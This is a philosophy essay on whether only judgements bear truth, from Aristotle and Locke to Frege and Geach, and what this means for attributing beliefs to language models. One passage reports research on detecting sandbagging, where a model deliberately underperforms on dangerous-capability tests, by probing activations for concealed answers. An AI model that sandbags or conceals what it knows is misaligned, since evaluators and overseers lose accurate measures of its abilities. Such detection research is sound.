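# Whether only judgements can be true or false, and what follows for attributing beliefs to neural networks

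## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about what kinds of thing can be true or false. In the seventeenth century, John Locke defended an old thesis that an idea merely present in the mind is neither, and that truth and falsehood begin when the mind affirms or denies something. The thesis now matters for neural networks too, because researchers report finding beliefs in the numbers that these programs compute, and beliefs can be false. It is much less obvious whether a list of numbers can be false, mistaken, or even about anything.

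Paris can illustrate the difference between a concept, a proposition, a supposition and a belief. A person uses the concept Paris whenever she thinks about the city. An example of a proposition is that Paris is the capital of Italy. A novelist planning an alternative history may suppose this, and a badly taught schoolchild may believe it.

The concept is neither true nor false, since someone who says only "Paris" has claimed nothing. The proposition is false on the usual modern view, because the capital of Italy is Rome, but its existence doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. What the novelist supposes is also false, but she knows that and has made no mistake. Only the child is mistaken, although the child and the novelist have the same proposition in mind.

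The old thesis conflates three claims that this example shows to be distinct. The first is that a single concept has no truth value (the logicians' term for truth or falsehood). Few people dispute this, and Aristotle already remarked that truth and falsity require combination, of names with verbs in speech or of elements in thought. The second is that a proposition has no truth value until somebody judges it, which is much disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositions*, Descartes treated particular acts of judgement as the primary bearers of truth, while the logician Gottlob Frege held that a proposition can be true even if no thinker has ever grasped it.

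The remaining claim is that only a state that takes something to be true can be mistaken. The novelist's case supports it, and so does the case of desire. Someone who believes a falsehood has made an error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) points out, but someone who wants things to be other than they are has not erred in the same way. Maps are harder to reconcile with the claim. A street map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is wrong, yet it takes nothing to be true. It has an accuracy condition, meaning a way the streets must be for the map to be correct, and that condition is not met. So the claim is plausible only if "mistaken" means something more than "inaccurate".

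A person can accept the claim about concepts and reject the claim about propositions, and doing so matters a good deal for neural networks. If propositions have truth values whether or not anyone judges them, a state inside a network could have a false content even though the network believes nothing. Otherwise, nothing in the network is true or false until the network can judge.

### Propositions, attitudes and beliefs

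A truth-bearer is anything that one can properly call true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists candidates including statements, sentences, propositions, theories, assertions, beliefs, opinions and doctrines. A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" express the same proposition, which an English speaker and a German speaker can both believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the shareable objects of belief and doubt and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This definition is already biased against the view that only judgements can be true or false, so it cannot settle the dispute.

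Content is what a speaker puts forward, and force is how she puts it forward. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut, but the first asks about it, the second orders it and the third asserts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts*, which uses this example, adds that merely expressing a proposition is not yet a move in a conversation. Suppose someone in a windowless room tests a microphone by saying "It's raining", and it happens to be raining outside. She has said something true without asserting anything. Language models output many true sentences, but the microphone case shows that truth alone does not make a sentence an assertion.

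The same division applies to states of mind. A propositional attitude is a state such as belief, hope, doubt or supposition that someone has towards a proposition. Its general form is "S *A*s that P", as in "the child believes that Paris is the capital of Italy". A novelist might suppose that it is, and someone else might hope that it will be. The word "belief" can therefore mean either the state of believing or the proposition believed. People who call a belief false usually mean the proposition, and they call a believer mistaken because she is in the state of believing it.

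Belief is the standing state of taking a proposition to be true. It needs no attention or feeling of conviction, so a woman who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but he holds the belief all the time. When he does think it, he is judging. A judgement is the act of taking something to be so, and it happens at a particular time, whereas a belief may last for decades.

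### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models.

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and parts of words where it is not. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, to which it adds information about the token's position. There is now one list per token, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the list at each position, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

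$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$. The feed-forward step works on each position separately, and only the attention step moves information between positions. For each position, the attention step computes how much to draw from that position and from each one to its left, as shares that sum to 1, and mixes in information in those proportions (*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism in detail). So only the last position, here the one for "is", has access to the whole input.

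After the last layer, the program converts the list at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese", with scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

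Philosophers also measure belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. Next-token probabilities are about how a text continues, so they should not be read in the same way. If the prompt is "In the novel, the capital of Italy is", perhaps after a page of alternative history, "Paris" may become the most likely next token without any change in what the model contains about Italy.

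The model's contents lie in its weights, the numbers in its tables and layers that govern every step of the calculation. In training, the program predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes a particular input. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a five-token input produces 160 lists, one for each token after each layer. If a network has anything like the sleeper's standing belief, the weights are the more natural place for it, since activations exist only while the network is processing an input.

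A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a human can name, such as French text or the city of Paris. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. They multiply an activation by this list, entry by entry, and add up the results. A high total indicates that the feature is present. "Feature" can also mean the thing in the world or in the text that the pattern stands for, which is how Yetman (2025) uses the word in *Representation in large language models*.

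A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a language model acts in a grid with a key and a door. The researchers joined the activations at three neighbouring tokens, 2,880 numbers each, into a list of 8,640. They trained separate probes to predict from this list where the agent was, whether it had the key and what state the door was in. They used 80% of the possible task states for training and the rest for testing, so a probe could not succeed by memorising individual states.

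### Two uses of "representation"

Engineers would readily say that these activations represent the door. In machine learning, the word "represent" applies to almost any internal encoding, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend that usage as helpful for engineering. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain how little is needed for a state to count as a representation in this sense. On the loosest use, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Yetman complains that such a broad word no longer picks out anything of theoretical interest.

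Philosophers usually require more of a representation. Yetman offers four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave reliably with regard to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printing works had in stock. A visitor uses the map to find her way through the streets but not to do anything involving the ink supply, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

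The difference matters here because the loose use doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, and it seems natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. But her visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, because the glasses flip every image in the same way. If representing were just carrying information, she would have misrepresented nothing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: an activation represents a property if it correlates with the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the activation could misrepresent the property.

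A state can meet all these conditions without being a belief. An activation could represent Paris in the strict sense and, like the concept Paris, be neither true nor false. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether the representations in language models amount to beliefs or knowledge.

### Why the question matters in practice

Researchers already routinely apply loaded words such as "know" to language models. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tries to detect "knowledge" that a model does not report. The concern is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. A model that conceals an answer and a model that never had it can output the same wrong letter, so Dingeto looks at the activations. The method takes the activation at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question and finds the direction that on average separates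 right options from wrong ones. On a new question, the model is said to "recognise" the option that scores highest along this direction. When a prompt told eight models to answer wrongly, the method still picked the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not know. In the modest sense used here, a model knows an answer if it gives that answer when nothing presses it to conceal it.

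"Belief" has no such settled meaning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, it is a set of probabilities that probes output about the agent's position, the key and the door. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) identifies each belief with a direction, the average change in a model's activations over a round of training. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures belief by how strongly the intermediate layers already favour the model's final answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer beliefs from outputs instead, and they begin by conceding significant uncertainty about whether the notion usefully describes language models at all. These four different quantities may turn out to be correlated, but their definitions don't guarantee it.

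Each of these reports raises three separate questions. Does the state have a content that can be true or false, such as that the door is open, or does it only mark a topic, such as doors? If so, does the system take that content to be true, or does it merely carry it, as the novelist carries the thought about Italy? If the system does take it to be true, is that enough to make it a believer?

How many of these questions need an answer depends on how the result will be used. A developer who has tried to delete hazardous knowledge from a model mainly wants to know whether anyone can still extract it, and it hardly matters whether the model ever believed it. Accusing a model of lying requires more, because a liar, as ordinarily understood, asserts something she takes to be false. A lie detector for language models can therefore detect lies only if the model takes some things to be true and others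 false. Smolin and Wilder note that researchers define some kinds of harmful behaviour by the intent behind them, and those definitions also assume that the model makes this distinction.

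## Why ideas were said to be neither true nor false

### Aristotle on combination

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle points out that the word "goat-stag" (a mythical animal, half goat and half deer) means something, but that nobody says anything true or false with it until they add "is" or "is not". The same goes for "man" and "white". He takes spoken words to be symbols of thoughts and expects both to follow the same rule, so in his view the mere thought of a goat-stag is neither true nor false. This is a hard case for his view because there are no goat-stags, so if a bare thought could be false, this one surely would be.

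For Aristotle, combining words is necessary for truth but not sufficient. The phrase "a footed animal with two feet" has several parts, but it is not a proposition until someone adds a verb. A prayer does contain a verb, yet Aristotle holds that it is neither true nor false. He leaves prayers to the study of rhetoric and poetry without explaining what they lack.

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle describes how the mind combines thoughts. Someone thinks separately of the diagonal of a square and of being incommensurable, and her mind then makes them into one thought. (Two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both.) Denials involve combination too, since a person who asserts that a white thing is not white has combined "not white" with it. But grasping what a thing essentially is, he says, can never be in error. He compares this with sight, since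 nobody goes wrong in seeing white, though she may go wrong in believing that the white thing is a man.

"Never in error" could mean always right, or it could mean not the kind of thing that can be right or wrong. Only the second meaning fits the thought of a goat-stag, since no goat-stag exists for the thought to be right about. Later writers shifted between the two meanings.

### Descartes and the idea of cold

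René Descartes took up the question because he wanted to know where his own mistakes came from. In *Meditations III-IV*, he reserves the word "idea" for thoughts that are like images of things, such as the thought of a man, a chimera or the sky. When he wills, fears, affirms or denies, he adds something to the image of what he is thinking about. He argues that ideas cannot properly be false if he considers them alone and does not refer them to anything else, since it is as true that he imagines a chimera as that he imagines a goat. Desires cannot be false either, because someone who wants a thing that doesn't exist really does want it. That leaves judgements as the thoughts that can be false, and the most common error in them is to judge that an idea resembles something outside the mind.

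It is true that Descartes imagines a chimera, but this is a truth about Descartes and does not show that his idea cannot be false. The same kind of truth holds of his judgements. If he judges that two and three make six, it is true that he judges so, but the judgement is still false. The argument depends on the condition that he does not refer the idea to anything else. His two ideas of the sun show why. To the eye the sun seems quite small, but by astronomical reasoning it is several times larger than the earth. The two ideas cannot both resemble the sun, and Descartes concludes that the visual one resembles it least. He therefore accepts that an idea can match its object well or badly, but he finds falsehood only when somebody judges that a bad match is a good one.

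A few pages later Descartes allows an exception. An idea is "materially false" if it represents a non-thing as a thing. His example is cold, which seems as real and positive as heat. If cold is only the absence of heat, the idea of cold presents something that isn't there, apparently before anyone has judged anything. According to the Descartes scholar Kurt Smith, material falsity originates in the faculty of representation, whereas ordinary falsity belongs to judgement and so originates in the will.

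The theologian Antoine Arnauld thought that the exception contradicted the rule. In his objection, published with Descartes's *Meditations*, he argued that if the supposedly false idea of cold represents an absence, it is true, because cold is an absence. If it represents something positive, it is not the idea of cold, and there is nothing wrong with it as an idea of something else. Only the judgement that it is the idea of cold is false, and Arnauld accused Descartes of confusing that judgement with the idea. He gave the example of idolaters, who apply the idea of God to something that is not God without making the idea itself false.

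Arnauld's dilemma rests on his assumption that the idea of cold is cold itself, as it exists in the intellect. If what an idea presents also determines what it is an idea of, then no idea can misrepresent its object. Portraits are different, because a bad portrait of the king is still a portrait of him.

Descartes could have rejected the assumption in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, but it is not clear whether he did. Much of his reply weakens the exception. He explains that he calls an idea materially false only because it gives its owner material for error. His idea of cold is the same whether or not cold is an absence, but it is so obscure that he cannot tell from it which is the case, so he may judge wrongly. This sort of falsity comes in degrees. Invented ideas of false gods give less scope for error than sensations of colour and cold do, and appetites give the most. A patient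 with dropsy, a disease in which the body retains fluid, feels thirsty and judges that a drink will do him good, when it will harm him. If this is all Descartes means, the exception disappears, because the error lies in the judgement.

In the same reply, however, Descartes says that an obscure idea is often "referred to" something other than what it is actually an idea of. *The Falsity of Non-Judgmental Cognitions in Descartes and Suarez* takes this to distinguish what an idea represents from what it appears to represent. On that reading, a materially false idea misrepresents its object whether or not anyone judges. Descartes also had a reason to want such ideas, since he hoped to discredit the concepts of the older physics, such as heaviness, as well as its claims. But he used the passive "referred" and did not say who or what does the referring. If the thinker does it, then referring looks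 very much like judging, and Arnauld was right.

### Locke's argument

The fullest version of the argument came almost fifty years after the *Meditations*. Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, takes the idea of a centaur, and claims that there is no more falsehood in it when it appears in the mind than there is in the name "centaur" when someone speaks or writes it. His reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

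1. Truth and falsehood always lie in an affirmation or a denial, in thought or in words.
2. An idea is a bare appearance in the mind, and to have one is not yet to affirm or deny anything.
3. So no idea is true or false until the mind affirms or denies something of it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Spinoza would have rejected the second premise, since he held that ideas themselves involve affirmation. Locke derives the first from his definition of truth in *Of Truth in General*, a later chapter of the same book. He defines truth as the joining or separating of signs according to whether the things they stand for agree or disagree. Words and ideas are both signs. Joining or separating words makes a verbal proposition, and joining or separating ideas makes a mental one.

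His example is a man who thinks of a square with a diagonal one inch long. The man can also think of dividing that diagonal into five, ten, a hundred or a thousand equal parts, and of some number of those parts being exactly as long as the side. By Pythagoras's theorem the side is $1/\sqrt{2}$ inches, or about 0.7071. If he divides the diagonal into ten parts, seven of them are slightly too short and eight are too long. If he divides it into a thousand, 707 are still slightly too short. No division will ever work. If $m$ parts out of $n$ were equal to the side, then

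$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad n^2 = 2m^2.$$

But the prime factors of a square number come in pairs, so $n^2$ contains the factor 2 an even number of times. Since $2m^2$ contains it an odd number of times, the two cannot be equal.

As long as the man merely has these ideas, nothing in his mind is true or false. If he takes the line to be divisible in this way, he joins the idea of the line to the idea of that divisibility and makes a false mental proposition. He makes a true one if he separates the two ideas, taking the line not to be divisible in this way.

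Locke is less clear about what joining ideas involves. He writes that the man makes a mental proposition whenever he "perceives, believes, or supposes" that the ideas agree or disagree. If supposing something for the sake of a story, as a novelist does, were enough, people could have true or false thoughts that they do not affirm. But Locke normally uses "suppose" to mean taking something for granted, which is a way of affirming it. Oddly, he also describes the man as having the idea of the line "being divisible, or not divisible" before joining any ideas. This idea looks very much like a complete thought that the man has not yet affirmed.

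Scholars disagree about whether Locke's theory allows for such thoughts. On one reading, the man first forms the proposition that the line is divisible in this way, and then affirms or denies it. On the other, forming the proposition and affirming it are a single act. *Locke on Knowledge and Judgement* (Li 2025) defends the second reading. Locke defines a mental proposition as ideas that the mind puts together or separates by perceiving or judging their agreement, so he can hardly have meant that the mind forms the proposition before perceiving or judging. The logician Peter Geach also read Locke this way, but thought the view a disastrous mistake, because people constantly use propositions without asserting them, for instance after "if".

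If this was a mistake, it was a natural one at the time. Weinberg explains in *Locke's Knowledge of Ideas* (2021) that Locke took "is" and "is not" to be marks by which a speaker shows that her mind is affirming or denying, and did not think they stand for ideas. The logic textbook that many scholars think influenced him most, by Pierre Nicole and the Arnauld who had objected to Descartes, likewise makes affirmation the main function of the verb. Someone who understands "is" in this way uses one word both to connect "line" with "divisible" and to assert that the connection holds, and may never notice the difference.

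Questions are the obvious difficulty for the single-act view. The man with the square can ask whether its side and diagonal are commensurable, and he seems to need the whole thought to ask this. The Locke scholar David Owen suggested that to entertain a proposition is to be midway between full assent and full dissent. That cannot be right in general, since the novelist entertains the thought about Italy while certain that it is false. Li prefers to say that the person asking has only the separate ideas in mind and uses words to build an interrogative sentence out of them. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear how a question is linked to its answer, given that the man who finds out that the two lengths are incommensurable has found out what he was asking about.

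### Ordinary talk of false ideas

Locke explains why people nevertheless talk about false ideas. He says the mind often refers an idea to something outside that idea and tacitly supposes that the two match. The supposition is true or false, and people then call the idea true or false too. He lists three things to which people usually refer their ideas.

People call an idea true or false when they suppose that it matches something else, such as the idea that other people have under the same name. Someone might think of a rich man who denies himself the food and clothing that his position calls for. That idea is not false, but if she calls it "frugality", she supposes that other people mean the same by the word, and they may not. People also compare their ideas with what really exists. The idea of a man matches something that has existed and the idea of a centaur does not, so if someone takes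 both for ideas of real creatures, the first counts as true and the second as false. Finally, people compare their ideas with real essences, the inner constitutions on which all of a thing's properties depend. By this standard, Locke thinks most or all ideas of substances are false, since even an expert's idea of gold contains only a few of the properties that follow from gold's constitution.

Locke treats sensations differently. If violets looked to one person the way marigolds look to another, and vice versa, neither would have a false idea, because each could still tell the flowers apart and use "blue" and "yellow" correctly. A sensation only has to correspond regularly to whatever in the object produces it. The case is much like Descartes's feeling of cold, and Locke agrees with Arnauld that such an idea is not false.

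The best evidence for the tacit judgement is that the same idea can involve a falsehood in one case and not in another. Locke imagines a figure with the legs, arms and body of a man and the head and neck of a horse. He makes no mistake if he supposes nothing about it. He may be wrong if he takes it to represent a real being, or to be what other people call a man. Someone might even call it a man without supposing that it exists or that the name fits, and Locke would consider the Name fantastical but not an error. An idea can also meet one standard and fail another. The idea of something yellow, heavy and malleable may be exactly what other people mean by "gold" and still fall far short of gold's real essence. If truth belonged to the idea alone, this idea would have to be both true and false.

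However, this explanation can make the thesis look impossible to refute. Whenever a critic produces an idea that seems false by itself, Locke can answer that there must have been an unnoticed, tacit judgement. He adds that the judgement may be one that the mind only "is supposed to make", which makes the thesis even harder to refute, because the judgement then apparently need not happen at all. For example, the sun looks small to an astronomer even though she knows how big it is. Locke could reply that she tacitly judges it to be small while openly judging it to be huge, but his only evidence for the tacit judgement would be that his theory requires it.

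His better reply is that she makes no such judgement, so her idea is not false. He would rather call ideas right or wrong than true or false, depending on whether they agree with the patterns people refer them to. In those terms, the look of the sun is only a poor match for the sun.

Tacit judgements can often be detected independently of the falsehood they are meant to explain, so Locke's thesis is open to refutation. For example, a man who tacitly takes his horse-headed figure for a real creature will be surprised to learn that no such creatures exist, while a man who is only daydreaming will not. An idea that was false without any such sign of a tacit judgement would count against Locke.

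Locke comes close to allowing that an idea can be false without a judgement. He writes that ideas simply considered cannot be wrong, "unless complex ones, wherein inconsistent parts are jumbled together". The idea of a round square would presumably be wrong whatever anyone supposed about it. *The Falsity of Non-Judgmental Cognitions in Descartes and Suarez* interprets Descartes's exception in a similar way, so that a materially false idea presents as possible something that cannot exist. Locke could insist that "wrong" does not mean "false" here, and that a jumble of inconsistent parts isn't an idea of anything. Even so, he has admitted that an idea can be defective before anyone judges.

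The reasoning about perfectly consistent ideas also has a gap. Locke's examples show that an idea is right or wrong only relative to some standard, but they don't show that a judgement must set that standard. Perhaps the mapmaker's judgement is what ties a street map to particular streets, but Locke gives no argument for this.

### Kant on the senses

Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion about perception. In *The Critique of Pure Reason*, he places truth and illusion in the judgement someone makes when thinking about an object, not in the object as intuited. An intuition is what the senses give a person of a particular thing. He adds that the senses do not err, because they make no judgements. An astronomer can't help seeing the moon as larger when it rises than later in the night, but this appearance does not deceive her.

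Kant's reason differs from Locke's. Locke uses a single category, the idea, for both the look of the moon and the concept of a moon. In his view, a lone idea lacks an act joining it to another. Kant thinks that intuitions and concepts differ in kind, and that a lone intuition lacks a concept. Until a person brings the moon under a concept such as "large", she has not thought of it as being one way rather than another, so there is nothing for her to get wrong.

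Kant also thinks that not every way of joining ideas makes a judgement. He complains that logicians define a judgement as a relation between two concepts without explaining what the relation is. Someone who notices that she feels pressure whenever she carries a body has connected the two only in her own experience. If she judges that the body is heavy, she claims that the two belong together in the object, whatever she feels.

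Kant also recognises judgements that nobody asserts. In his example, "If there is perfect justice, the wicked are punished", the speaker does not assert that there is perfect justice. Kant still calls the if-clause a "problematic" judgement, and he allows that such judgements can be plainly false. For Kant, therefore, a thought with the right structure can be a judgement even if nobody endorses it.

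### Which premise carries the argument

An idea of a centaur, unlike the belief that centaurs exist, has no predicative structure and involves no commitment. A person who merely has the idea is not thinking *that* anything is so. The ideas of a goat-stag and a chimera also lack both features, so none of these examples can show which feature matters to whether something can be true or false. A better test would be a complete thought, such as that centaurs exist, considered by someone who neither affirms nor denies it.

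Francisco Suárez, a Spanish philosopher of the generation before Descartes, had discussed such a case in the passage that Descartes cites in defence of material falsity. According to *The Falsity of Non-Judgmental Cognitions in Descartes and Suarez*, he imagines a person who quotes the line "The fool said in his heart: there is no God" without asserting or denying it. Suárez held that only judgements are false in the proper sense. But he also held that people can apprehend a composition like this without judging it, and that the thought then has a kind of falsity, like the falsity in a sign that signifies something false.

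Locke would find this case hard even to describe. On his account, complex ideas also combine simpler ones. The idea of a barking horse, for instance, combines the shape and size of a horse with the power of barking. The thought that a horse barks joins ideas too, so Locke can distinguish it from the idea of a barking horse only by saying that the mind affirms the thought. For him, affirmation therefore supplies the predicative structure that turns a collection of ideas into something that can be true. It also commits the thinker to the result.

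The idea of a centaur has no predicative structure, which is enough to explain why it is neither true nor false. Nobody could commit herself to a centaur, any more than she could believe "Paris", because there is nothing to affirm or deny. Lack of commitment would make a difference only to a complete thought that nobody has affirmed, and for that case Locke offers no argument beyond his assumption that to form a thought is already to affirm it.

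## Whether a thought can be true before anyone judges it

### Grasping, judging and asserting

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician whose work began modern logic, held that people constantly consider complete thoughts without affirming them. By a "thought" he meant what most philosophers now call a proposition, not an episode in somebody's mind. In Frege's *Late Fragments on Logic*, to judge is to recognise inwardly that a thought is true, and to assert is to communicate that recognition. A detective who wonders whether the butler was in Rome on Tuesday has grasped a thought without judging it true or asserting it. She judges that same thought true when she finds his name in a hotel register, and asserts it when she tells the court.

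Frege also held that a thought belongs to nobody's mind. Different people can grasp the same thought, and he compared it with a physical body, which exists before anyone takes hold of it. In a draft letter of 1914, which van der Schaar (2018) translates in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*, he calls judging an inner mental process but insists that truth "is independent of the knowing agent". He thought it as absurd to call a dance of molecules in the brain true as to call an eddy in a river true. Presumably he would have said the same of the numbers in a neural network. But it would not follow that such numbers cannot express anything true or false, since people express thoughts in ink, which is not itself true.

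Frege's essay *Negation* (1919) uses questions to argue that grasping a thought must differ from judging it to be true. Anyone who asks whether it is raining has to understand the question before she knows the answer. If understanding it meant judging that it is raining, she would not need to ask. She must also be able to understand a question when the right answer is no, so people can grasp false thoughts. Proofs by contradiction depend on this. To prove that a square's diagonal and side are not in a whole-number ratio, a mathematician supposes that they are and derives a contradiction. She has to understand the supposition to refute it, even if she never believes it.

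Locke thought that a man who considers a square makes a proposition by joining his ideas. Frege held that the parts of the thought were already arranged before the man judged anything, and that judging does not create or change the thought.

### The argument from "if"

A defender of the old thesis could accept that people grasp thoughts without judging them, and still deny that a merely grasped thought is true or false. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, used an observation of Frege's to close off this reply. The observation, which he called "the Frege point", is that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. The argument that philosophers now name after both men needs only a short piece of reasoning:

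1. If it is raining, the match is off.
2. It is raining.
3. So the match is off.

Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. It is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Suppose a cricket club's secretary asserts the first premise in a windowless office. She has not asserted that it is raining, and she may well think it is dry. Then she goes outside, gets wet and asserts the second premise. She has now used the words "it is raining" twice but asserted that it is raining only once.

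The words must mean the same thing both times. Otherwise her reasoning would be invalid, like this argument: "If Anna is at the bank, she can withdraw money. Anna is at the bank, fishing. So she can withdraw money." Asserting that it is raining therefore cannot change what the words mean.

The clause must also contribute a truth value when nobody asserts it. On the simplest account of "if", the truth value of a conditional sentence depends only on the truth values of its two clauses:

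| It is raining | The match is off | If it is raining, the match is off |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid because its conclusion is true in the only row of the truth table where both premises are true. But someone who asserts only "if P then Q" asserts neither P nor Q. If a clause had no truth value unless somebody asserted it, none of the table's four rows would apply to her sentence.

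Many philosophers think the everyday "if" is more complicated than this table. Geach avoids that dispute by making the point with "or". "Either it is raining or the sprinkler is on" is true if at least one half is true, although the speaker asserts neither half.

One could reply that the clause has no truth value yet and would have one only if somebody asserted it on its own. Geach points out that this is plausible only if the clause would keep its present sense when asserted. But if that sense already settles which truth value the clause would have, someone who gives this reply is only refusing to use the word "true". Geach calls such a refusal a "conventionalist sulk", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Antony Flew.

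The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had proposed a different solution. He held that the clauses of a conditional are no more statements than a licence to export bicycles is a bicycle. He took the whole conditional to be a licence to infer that the match is off from the premise that it is raining. Geach replied that no licence can make an invalid inference valid. "It is raining, so the match is off" is not valid by itself, since many matches go ahead in the rain. It becomes valid once the conditional is added as a premise, and a premise has to be something that can be true. Geach thought that the word "statement" had misled Ryle, because "unasserted statement" sounds like a contradiction in terms.

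The argument is best known in ethics, where Geach used it against the theory that calling an act bad is only a way of condemning it. A father does not condemn anything just by telling his son that if an act is bad, it is also bad to make a younger brother do it.

Frege's example of a conditional refutes the claim that a proposition is true or false only when somebody judges or asserts it. A person can accept that if the accused was in Rome at the time, he did not commit the murder, without knowing where he was or whether he did it. This is one judgement, but it involves three thoughts: the whole conditional and each of its clauses.

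The argument does not affect the claim about single concepts, since "Paris" cannot stand after "if" as a complete clause. Nor does it prove that thoughts exist outside space and time, and Geach says that one can accept the Frege point without accepting Frege's theory of thoughts. The argument also concerns parts of what someone does assert, so one might still ask about thoughts that nobody has ever affirmed. Geach returns to Aristotle's goat-stag to address these. "There is a goat-stag" is false, whether or not anyone has asserted it. If its falsity depended on someone's having asserted it, and nobody ever had, then nobody could truthfully say that it is false that there is a goat-stag.

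### Replies on Locke's behalf

Powell's *Lockean Propositions* raises the same problem for Locke, who took "is" to mark the speaker's act of affirming. On this view, a secretary who says "If it is raining, the match is off" expresses the belief that it is raining, which she may not have. Critics say that Locke, like Arnauld and Nicole in their textbook, the Port-Royal *Logic*, confused forming a proposition with judging it.

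Walter Ott, a historian of philosophy, denies that they made this mistake. He reads them as often using "judgement" to mean the act of joining two ideas into a proposition, which is separate from assenting to it. When the secretary says "if it is raining", she joins her ideas without assenting to the proposition that it is raining.

Powell grants that this would give Locke a more plausible theory, but he doubts that it was Locke's. His main worry is about communication, which Locke considered the chief purpose of language. If "It is raining" showed only that the speaker had joined two ideas, her hearers would have no reason to conclude that she believed it. Someone who answered "It is not raining" would not be disagreeing with her, since one person can join two ideas and another can separate them without conflict. On Ott's reading, Locke would need a further account of how people assert things,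 and he doesn't supply one.

Powell prefers a reply that Jennifer Marušić has suggested. On this reply, Locke did treat forming a proposition and judging it as one act, but a person can have an idea of an act without performing it. Someone who has never seen a blue tiger can still form the idea of seeing one. She gets the idea of seeing from having seen other things, and combines it with her ideas of blue and of a tiger. The secretary can likewise form the idea of believing that it is raining without believing it. When she asserts her conditional, she affirms a connection between that belief and the belief that the match is off. The word "is" would have to work differently after "if", but Locke allowed that small words such as "but" have several uses.

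This reply explains how the secretary avoids committing herself to rain. Powell admits that it does not easily explain why she would contradict herself if she accepted both premises and denied the conclusion. On this account, she would at most sound odd, like someone who says that it is raining but that she doesn't believe it.

Some conditionals also don't fit the proposal. A worker in a windowless office could sensibly say, "If it is raining, nobody in this room believes that it is." But she could not sensibly believe both that it is raining and that nobody in the room believes it. She is connecting the rain itself with her colleagues' ignorance, so she needs the thought that it is raining, not just the idea of somebody believing it.

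### Brentano and Russell

The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano avoided Locke's difficulty by separating judging from joining ideas. Kriegel, in *Belief-that and Belief-in*, explains that Brentano started from presentations, in which something appears to a person without her taking a view of it. To judge is to accept or reject what is presented. A small child who accepts Santa Claus and her older brother who rejects him have the same thing in mind and differ only in their attitudes to it.

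Brentano thought that to judge is always to accept or reject a thing, however complicated, and never a proposition. To judge that some dogs are cute is to accept a cute dog. To judge that all dogs are cute is to reject a dog that is not cute. Even the conditional judgement that if a dog has three legs then it is cute amounts to rejecting a three-legged dog that is not cute.

If Brentano was right, the old thesis that only judgements can be true or false could be kept in a better form. People could have something in mind without judging it, as Frege insisted, but what they had in mind would be an object, such as a dog, which is neither true nor false. Only their acceptance or rejection of it could be true or false. However, Brentano counted perceptions as judgements, so on his version of the thesis a person could be wrong simply because a lemon looks yellow to her when it isn't.

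Geach thought that the Frege point refuted this too. His example is "Either there is a Loch Ness monster or many observers have been unreliable." The speaker neither accepts nor rejects the monster, yet the clause "there is a Loch Ness monster" contributes something that the phrase "a Loch Ness monster" could not. Brentano might answer that the speaker rejects a more complicated thing, a situation in which the monster is absent and the observers are reliable. But an absence is hardly a thing in Brentano's sense, so this paraphrase is much less convincing than the ones about dogs.

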